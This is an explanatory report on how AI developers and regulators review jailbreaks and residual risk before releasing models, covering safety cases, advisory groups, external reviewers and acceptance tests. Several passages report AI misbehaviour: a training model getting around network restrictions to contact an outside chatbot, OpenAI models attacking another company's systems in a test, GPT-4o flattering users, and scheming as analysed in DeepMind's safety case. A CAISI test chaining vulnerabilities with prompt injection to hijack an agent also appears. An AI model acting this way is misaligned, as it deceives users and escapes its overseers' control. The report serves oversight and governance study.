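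Because Anthropic had found no damage, the new rating mainly reflected lower confidence in what it knew. Another incident on the same platforms supports that caution. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic had not noticed the problem itself, but contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

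### What regulators and the public receive

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model that the code's safety rules cover. They send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They have to describe the model, its tests and its safeguards, and justify their decision to proceed. They also include any reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check whether a grader was right to mark an answer as harmless.

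Signatories must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and OpenAI has said it documents them. For a jailbreak, one such condition might be that somebody publishes the technique. A company that had written this down before launch would find it harder to argue later that publication made no difference. The public gets at most a summary of the Model Report.

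Most of what the public learns about a new model's weaknesses comes from its system card. Anthropic uses its cards mainly to assess dangerous capabilities, and its Risk Reports to explain how far safeguards reduce the danger. System cards still contain some of the most specific public records of known weaknesses, such as AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and the prompt-injection rates for Opus 4.6.

A system card is less useful for judging a release beforehand, because it appears after the company has decided. The company also chooses which findings to include. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had disclosed these limitations in an internal Capability Report. The company thought the tests were unlikely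 to have substantially underestimated the models. Readers of the internal report could question that judgement, but an outsider who saw only the scores would not have known about the limitations.

### How a safety case links claim, argument and evidence

In a safety case, the author explains what the test results prove instead of leaving readers to work it out from a list. The author starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a model won't make serious cyberattacks significantly more likely. They then break it into smaller claims, explain why these would together establish the main one, and give evidence for each.

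Suppose a developer argues that a novice hacker would need a long series of answers, and that its safeguards would either block the series or detect it in time. It supports the blocking claim with a red-team exercise and the detection claim with a trial in which monitoring caught 19 of 20 simulated attackers within an hour. If testers then find a universal jailbreak, the blocking claim fails and the whole case depends on the monitoring trial. Reviewers would know to examine that trial next, for instance by asking whether the simulated attackers spread their requests over several accounts. This dependence would be much harder to spot in a summary that gave only an average attack success rate.

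Google DeepMind published a real safety case in 2025 about a different danger called scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't able to cause severe harm in this way. It argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

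- H requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
- Therefore, the model cannot cause H.

DeepMind used published research and its own threat analysis to argue that a model needs stealth and awareness to cause severe harm. It tested Gemini on stand-in tasks to show that the model lacked these abilities. If both claims are true, it follows that Gemini can't cause severe harm. More tests of this kind could make the second claim more certain, but if a model could cause severe harm without those abilities, even perfect test results would do little to show that Gemini couldn't.

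### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months testing that reasoning. They first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then applied Assurance 2.0, a structured method for building and challenging safety arguments. Two reviewers split the argument between them, listed every reason they could find to doubt their half, and criticised each other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause harm and developed arguments for the opposite conclusion.

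The reviewers' most concrete objection was to DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be unusually good at hiding its actions. The reviewers replied with two accidents that didn't require anyone to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

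CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses were less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. But they show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change, which is enough to undermine DeepMind's reasoning about what people can't do.

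The reviewers had to choose their own threshold for severe harm because DeepMind's paper didn't define it. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and external safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind didn't specify how long the case would remain valid, although it depended on Gemini lacking certain abilities and developers are working to improve some of them. Similar gaps would weaken a claim about jailbreaks, since an attack that fails on a model with one set of tools and classifiers may work on the same model with a different set.

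The reviewers had little access to DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. If DeepMind had produced detailed analyses of hazards and safety requirements, the reviewers didn't see them. They also couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. Some of the gaps may therefore exist only in the published version. The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weak points, which gave them more to criticise than most developers' public justifications would have.

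A reviewer given greater access may still find a developer's argument inadequate. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared non-public material about its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim. This doesn't show that the risk is high, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on the "very low" rating until Anthropic has a better argument for it.

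### A specimen residual-risk entry

The table contains an example entry for an invented exploit in a fictional model. The last column gives a rough judgement of how often OpenAI and Anthropic publish this kind of information about individual exploits. Their internal documents may contain more.

| Field | Illustrative entry | In published documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Model Q 2.0, release candidate 4, with answer classifier 7. No tests yet on Model Q 1.8. | Partly: usually the model, seldom the classifier version |
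| Conditions | Universal jailbreak for hacking requests in the coding product. Needs tool access, a skilled prompter and about 15 messages. Not public. | Partly, in general terms |
| Measured success | Two experts found it in 31 hours. It worked on 17 of 20 test tasks, with up to ten attempts each (95% interval: 62–97%). After a patch, it worked on 3 of 20 (3–38%). | Usually, but often as an average over many attacks |
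| Severity | Medium at discovery and now. Speeds up exploit writing for people with some experience, compared with tools available on 4 January 2027. | Usually for a whole category of risk, seldom for one exploit |
| Safeguards tried | Retrained answer classifier, now running. Account monitoring, which caught 8 of 10 simulated attackers within a day. | Usually, in general terms |
| Cost of a full fix | A stricter threshold cuts success to 0 of 20 but blocks another 0.4% of harmless coding requests. A more precise classifier would take six weeks. | Usually omitted |
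| Owner | Head of cyber safeguards | Usually omitted |
| Proposed decision | Release at the current threshold, with tool access for verified users only | Partly: usually the decision on the whole model |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or the next model version if sooner | Usually omitted |
| Events that reopen it | Someone publishes the technique, investigators confirm real misuse, a weekly retest succeeds on more than 5 of 20 tasks, or the company widens tool access | Occasionally, in general terms |

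Reviewers who know what the full fix would require can compare alternatives. They might prefer to block another 0.4% of harmless coding requests for six weeks instead of relying on user verification. They can also see that even if the stricter threshold stopped the attack on all 20 tasks tested, it might still fail on up to about 14% of similar tasks.

When the acceptance expires, someone has to look at the weakness again, and the owner is responsible for making sure they do. Without an expiry date and an owner, a temporary acceptance can easily become permanent because nobody has a reason to reopen it.

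Developers have a good reason not to publish the conditions under which an attack works, but much less reason to withhold the cost of a fix or the date of the next review, since neither would help an attacker much. Developers sometimes publish what would change their minds. Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview included a section on observations that could change the company's assessment, although that report concerned harmful actions by the model itself, not jailbreaks.

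### How findings get lost before they reach the summary

An average can hide the most important result. Suppose testers try 100 attacks in each of ten subjects, and 1% of attacks succeed in each of the first nine subjects but 60% succeed in the tenth. The overall success rate is 6.9%, so a manager could accurately report that the safeguards stop 93% of attacks. A reviewer who read only that figure would not know that most attacks in one subject succeed. Reporting the worst subject's success rate beside the average would prevent this.

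Short ratings also leave out disagreement. Before publishing its August Risk Report, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents. The Next Web reports that, according to the model's review, senior people had argued both for and against raising the rating for misaligned AI. A reader who saw only the final rating, "low", would not have known this. The model also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. A Claude model is not an independent judge of claims about Claude, but Anthropic published the criticisms and accepted that they were fair.

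Redaction can remove evidence that readers need to judge a conclusion. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) withheld text that was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse its models. METR and an internal stress-testing team could read the withheld text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Public readers can see that text is missing but can't tell how much it matters. In August, Anthropic redacted an entire incident that the Mythos 5 review had rated among the most informative about the model's alignment. The review argued that a less detailed version could have been public. A developer could similarly withhold a jailbreak technique but publish its severity, its success rate and how long it remained unfixed.

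Results may also come from a different version of the model than the one people use. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, to find out what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. These results don't show how often the released model refuses. Reviewers who read a summary that names only the model would not learn of this difference, or of any change to the classifiers between testing and launch.

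Reviewers may assess a text that the public never sees. METR wrote two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, one of the text it originally received and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommended the original review to readers and promised another if the final changes materially affected its opinion. It also published an appendix on the differences, so readers can tell which criticisms of the original text still apply to the revised one.

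## Who reviews the evidence and who can overrule them

At most large AI developers, the people who examine the safety evidence before a release advise executives, who can launch the model against their advice. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests, and the review group recommends offering the model only to verified users. The chief executive may agree, or may launch it to everyone. The group's influence depends on whether the chief executive has to give reasons for overruling it, and on whether anyone with more authority hears about the disagreement before the launch.

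### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report and judges how much risk of severe harm remains. The *Preparedness Framework* lists three possible responses. The group can recommend the release if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, or ask for more tests if it isn't sure. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or a more limited release, such as the one to verified users in the example. OpenAI expects the group to keep its requests as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

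The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without its participation. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster", meaning its members can't stop a launch by withholding their advice.

The group does make the final decision on some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which determine what testers look for. It also decides whether a model comes under the framework when that's unclear. A model outside the framework doesn't need a Safeguards Report, so nobody would have to assess its jailbreaks in one.

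OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. OpenAI says it aims to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Members who often oppose launches also depend on the leaders they oppose for reappointment. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group can send leadership a single recommendation even when its members are evenly divided.

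The board of directors is above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Board oversight is the strongest formal check in the framework, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the committee before leadership rejects the group's advice. If the board found out a week after launch, it could still withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, but attackers would have had a week to use it.

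This process doesn't cover many adversarial weaknesses, because they fall far below the framework's threshold for severe harm. For example, a prompt injection that lets a thief read one customer's email could be very serious for that customer but wouldn't meet that threshold. Someone else at the company has to decide whether to launch with it.

The group also relies on other staff for its evidence. OpenAI created a Preparedness team in 2023 and advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it's hiring a head safety executive to mitigate AI risks*. The job included tracking dangerous capabilities and developing ways to reduce the risks. One press account claimed that OpenAI had dissolved the team, which the company denied. Both sides could be describing the same reorganisation, in which staff moved to other teams and continued the work. Whether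 the team still exists matters less to a reviewer than whether the people who test the safeguards report to a manager responsible for the launch date.

These rules date from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### OpenAI's reviews before the launch decision

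Delaying a model that is ready to launch is expensive, and customers may be waiting for it. OpenAI now also reviews models earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

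During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring the model and isolating it from the internet. Before employees start using the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI also switches on classifiers against hacking and biological weapons, configured as they will be for the public.

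The internal stage should reveal many false positives, since thousands of employees will trigger the classifiers while doing legitimate tasks. It is a much weaker test for jailbreaks because few employees will spend weeks attempting them. Most of the evidence about what attackers could do therefore still comes just before the public launch, when OpenAI repeats its automated attacks and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

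日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and that the board's committee oversees them. The word "may" means OpenAI can move a model forward without involving the group. That is reasonable for a small update to an old model, but a reviewer would want the group's involvement to be mandatory for a model with a known universal jailbreak.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration and is working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. The documents would mostly cover what the model might do by itself during training, but they could also help with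 jailbreaks if they gave reviewers an early list of the safeguards that the public release will depend on.

### When Anthropic's board and Trust must approve

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive a Risk Report after management has approved it, and do not have to approve it themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception. Both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists. For example, both would have to approve if Anthropic conceded that a model could help someone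 make a chemical weapon but argued that a competitor's model already offers the same help. Their approval would not be needed if Anthropic argued only that the model's own risk is very low.

The rule puts the extra check where a company could most easily excuse a dangerous release by pointing to its competitors. But management writes the argument, so it has some control over whether the check applies. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could leave competitors out of the argument and claim that the safeguards are good enough on their own. Reviewers would then have to ask whether the evidence supports that stronger claim.

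Regular Risk Reports cover models that are already public, so if the board and the Trust first see the argument in one, they can refuse to approve it but can't prevent the release. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, which they think would be a relatively small burden.

The Trust has gained some powers since the February 2026 rewrite. Under version 3.2, which took effect in April, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Version 3.3, from May, changed how Anthropic updates its assessment of individual models between regular reports.

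Outside review is compulsory only when the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. The reviewer assesses, among other things, whether the redactions change the report's conclusions. Williams and Freund welcome the new reports but conclude that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

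### Who decides about hacking jailbreaks at Anthropic

The rules above may not apply to hacking jailbreaks, the kind that has caused Anthropic the most trouble. One led to export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had removed the references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy that February. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't explain the change, and that hacking had never been a formal risk category, only one under "active assessment". They suggest the company may have come to think that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

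Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and that framework does include cyberattacks. But the law behind it, California's SB 53, is aimed at catastrophes, so the law is a poor fit for a jailbreak that would help criminals break into a few hundred small businesses.

For jailbreaks below that level, the most detailed public process is the reporting programme and severity scale that Anthropic introduced after the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic doesn't say there, or in its other published rules, who may accept a jailbreak that is still unresolved at launch.

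The gap also affects the rule about marginal risk. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly on marginal risk, by showing that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If it had made a marginal-risk argument about chemical weapons in a Risk Report, the board and the Trust would have had to approve the report. Risk Reports don't cover hacking, so making that argument about a hacking jailbreak apparently doesn't require their approval.

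### Review bodies at other developers

Most large developers promise some form of internal oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features these policies share, though each company arranges it differently. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk governance is one of its four main subjects.

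The table compares five developers using frameworks they published in 2025: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, so a reviewer should check the current edition before relying on any row.

| Company | Who reviews | Who decides | Veto or advice | Published record |
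|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies, such as safety councils | The same bodies, for models that reach a capability threshold | Closest to a veto: release only after the body finds the safety case adequate | Model cards and some separate safety reports |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Advice | Capabilities, limitations and risk classification |
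| Meta | Research and product teams, with other specialists as needed | A leadership team | Advice | Model cards and research papers |
| Amazon | The evaluation team, which reports to senior leaders | Senior leadership | Advice | Safety evaluation information at launch |
| xAI | Staff assigned responsibility for particular risks | Not clearly specified | Not clearly specified | Model cards |

Google DeepMind's arrangement formally gives reviewers the most power, but its governance bodies consist of the company's own people. Their independence depends on who appoints them and whether a more senior executive can reverse their decisions. Microsoft's arrangement is easier to follow because it separates the staff who recommend a release from the executives who approve it. However, the executives "or their delegates" can give that approval, which makes it harder for outsiders to know how senior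 the decision-maker was.

### The dispute over advisory groups

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommended in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. One argument for this is that a chief executive has to answer to investors, customers and staff who want the new model, and a competitor may be about to launch one. A delay hurts the company immediately and visibly, while the harm from a jailbreak is uncertain and would fall mostly on people outside the company. If the executive can always overrule the reviewers, their objections carry less weight as the pressure to launch grows.

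Supporters of executive control reply that somebody has to weigh all the consequences, including the benefits people lose when a useful model is late. A group whose only job is to prevent harm will get the blame for a disaster but little credit for a good launch, so it may keep asking for more tests. Because no model is free of jailbreaks, such a group could always find a reason to refuse a release.

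Giving one executive the final decision also makes it clear who is responsible. If the group had a veto, a chief executive could defend a bad release by saying the group had allowed it. The US military and civilian agencies likewise make a named official accept a risk instead of leaving the decision to a committee of experts. But the military also requires the equipment's users to agree to the most serious risks, and OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule.

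A veto might also change less than its supporters hope if leadership still chooses the group's members every year, because it can choose people who are unlikely to use the veto. A veto could even make the group less critical, since leaders may tolerate blunt critics in an advisory group but keep them out of one that can stop a launch. Changing who appoints the members could do more for their independence than giving them a veto.

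The board could also take a larger role without running every release. Leadership could still override the group, but only after sending the board's committee the group's advice and a signed explanation for rejecting it. In the opening example, the chief executive would have to explain in writing why a public launch was acceptable despite the universal jailbreak, and the committee would have, say, two days to object. This would slow only the launches on which the group and leadership disagree. It would also create a count of overrides, which outsiders currently lack. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to disclose when leadership has rejected the group's advice.

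None of these arrangements helps if the group approves a release because it never heard about the problem.

### How warnings fail to reach the people who decide

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a well-documented example. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. After an especially bad case in April 1985, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to prevent further flights until engineers dealt with the problem or someone formally waived the constraint. The manager of the booster project then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

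The accident killed seven people. The Rogers Commission, which investigated it, found that the senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider them. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, also warned that the seals might not work in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice, and the officials who approved the launch never heard about the discussion.

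A waiver like this is a risk acceptance made at too low a level, by someone responsible for delivering boosters on time. Each safe flight also made the next waiver look more reasonable, but 24 successful flights in a row are consistent with a loss rate of up to about 12%, by the same calculation testers use when no attack succeeds. An AI developer can make the same mistake if a safeguards manager accepts a weakness in one release and carries the acceptance over to the next because nothing bad has happened. The developer can prevent this by sending every open acceptance, with the number of times it has been renewed, to the people who decide on the launch.

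Decision-makers can also receive a warning and give it too little weight. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, though no attacker was involved. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests looked good and that users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before deployment, so no test results supported their concern. OpenAI launched the update, began withdrawing it three days later and concluded that it had made the wrong call.

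Reviewers can also easily discount a human red-teamer's doubts. An expert may suspect that a patch covers only the examples in the test but have no time to prove it before launch. That suspicion looks vague beside a table showing that the patched attack succeeds 0% of the time. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat such concerns as a possible reason to block a launch even when the measurements look good. A review group can apply that rule by asking testers directly what they expect to fail next.

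A warning may not lead to quick action even when somebody notices it at once. On 20 September 2026 a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. The company has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody must still give the order. OpenAI also stops a research run automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, so staff don't have to find someone with the authority to decide.

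### Recorded dissent and protected reporting

A final decision-maker learns more from a record of reviewers' disagreements than from a single recommendation. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, but its framework does not explicitly require a record of dissenting views. If five members supported a launch and four thought that a jailbreak that enabled hacking made it too dangerous, the chief executive could receive the same recommendation as if all nine had agreed.

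NASA's project management rules now include a formal process for dissent. The people who disagree jointly write down the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations, then take the issue to the next level of management. An AI developer could use almost the same process. In a dispute over a jailbreak, both sides might agree that it worked on 17 of 20 tasks but disagree about whether account monitoring would catch an attacker in time. An executive could then ask for a test of the monitoring, which would be more useful than more jailbreak tests.

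Written dissent can make cautious people more willing to speak, but it also makes them easier to identify and punish. Protected reporting channels are meant for someone who doesn't trust their manager, or whose earlier warning led to no action. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible violation of the *Preparedness Framework*, and the company promises to investigate. Anthropic has an anonymous channel. In February 2026 it also adopted a broader policy against retaliation, which it published in March. The policy lets employees ask informally whether something might break the rules before they make a formal report.

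These channels work best when someone has broken a clear rule, such as by skipping a required test. OpenAI's rules allow its chief executive to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so an employee who thinks such a decision is reckless may have no violation to report.

California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. Companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This lets employees get a warning past managers who might suppress it. But quarterly reporting is too slow when a tester finds a universal jailbreak three days before a launch.

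日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publicly disclose a case in which its safeguards failed, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about publication. In these disputes the group decides rather than advises, although leadership still appoints its members.

Employees will judge these promises partly by what happens to colleagues. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems during a test. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since its researchers handle secrets that a competitor or attacker could use. But employees who can't see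 the evidence may become more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators, even when the rules allow it.

### Government testing before release

Government testers are less exposed to this pressure because the company doesn't employ them. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with AISI in the UK and with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI's experts got early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version.

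The experts found two new security vulnerabilities. At first they thought attackers couldn't exploit them because other protections blocked the way. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

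A review group could reasonably have rated the first version of this finding as harmless. The attack required expertise in both conventional software security and hijacking AI agents, which a company might split between teams that each see only half of the problem. Early access for a government institute also doesn't guarantee a warning before launch. In this case, the experts used that access mainly to learn about the system, and they demonstrated the attack on a product that people were already using.

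Government testers can't stop a release under these agreements, even when they give a warning in time. With GPT-5.6, AISI's role was to provide evidence, much like an advisory group's but with more independence. OpenAI released the model despite AISI's findings. A company that ignored such a warning would take a larger reputational risk than one that ignored its own staff, provided that the public learned of the warning. The public could learn of AISI's findings because OpenAI reported them in the system card.

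### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can follow a problem through internal records instead of testing only the finished product. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI announced the first four agreements in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

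OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out independent assessments. Depending on the assessment, they can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the programme to its promise of such assessments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. California had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

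Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. thezvi reports that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

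METR had proposed a broader survey but will look for misbehaviour only in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's tests of how well models follow their developers' intentions, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work.

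Critics say this is far less than employee-level access. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, where employees might discuss a problem months before it appears in a report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably be unacceptable to an employee who wanted to warn them about a manager.

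Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is useful because readers will at least know where evidence is missing. The three dismissed researchers argue that the arrangement as a whole still makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and they regard it as a retreat from Altman's promise.

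OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Slack messages contain personal information and trade secrets, which justifies some limits on outsiders' access, but these concerns already existed when Altman made his promise.

The programme will probably reveal little about known jailbreaks, because the assessments focus on what models do during training and internal use. thezvi's main criticism is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor with that task could compare the red-teamers' findings with the Safeguards Report, see which findings reached the Safety Advisory Group, and count how often leadership rejected the group's advice. Transluce may come closest to this role, because it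 and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

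## The tests used to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable

Once reviewers know how well the safeguards work, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose testers found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests, engineers patched it, and everyone expects attackers to find a similar one within weeks. Two executives could agree on this and still disagree about the launch, because one is judging how dangerous the model is and the other only how much danger it adds to what competitors have already released.

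Developers mainly use the four tests in the table, often more than one at a time.

| Test | A release passes if | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The risk is below a level set in advance | OpenAI in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic until February 2026, both without a published number |
| Sufficient safeguards | The safeguards are strong enough for what the model can do | OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* |
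| Marginal risk | The release adds little to the risk that already exists | Anthropic since February 2026, and OpenAI in a clause about competitors |
| Benefits against risks | The expected benefits justify the expected harm | Anthropic in its Risk Reports |

### A fixed limit on risk

A company that uses a fixed limit decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then compares the estimated risk of a release with that limit. Aviation regulators, for example, want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates from tests of individual parts and decades of failure records.

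The limit on remaining risk stays the same when the launch date approaches or a competitor releases a new model. An executive who wants to launch a model that exceeds it has to change the limit, and colleagues are more likely to notice that change than a generous reading of the evidence.

AI developers have much less to base an estimate on, because they have no long record of AI-enabled catastrophes to count and attacks aren't random failures. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 1%, they will disagree about whether the risk is below a limit of 0.1%.

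Developers are often unsure what a model can do. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had become available by the time such studies finished.

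### What "acceptable" means in OpenAI's framework

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may deploy a model if the residual risk is within acceptable levels after allowing for a safety margin. If the risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI gives no number for the acceptable level, either as a probability of severe harm or as something testers could measure, such as the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

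OpenAI publishes a scale of what models can do. For hacking, a Tier 1 model offers help similar to public resources, or useful technical assistance with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI has a similar scale for biological and chemical weapons. Most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory. It has no developed tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring may address better than tests before launch.

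These tiers describe the model's abilities, not the risk that remains after safeguards. A Tier 2 model stays in Tier 2 however long an expert needs to find a jailbreak. To judge the remaining risk, OpenAI also considers the severity and probability of harm, and whether the safeguards are proportionate to it. It estimates severity and probability for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but it hasn't published which combinations of the two it would refuse to accept.

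Suppose an expert finds a universal jailbreak for hacking in a Tier 2 model after 31 hours. An outsider can't tell from the framework whether 31 hours is enough or OpenAI would have wanted 300. The text allows OpenAI either to hold the model back or to launch it, so in practice a risk is acceptable if the company's leadership judges it to be.
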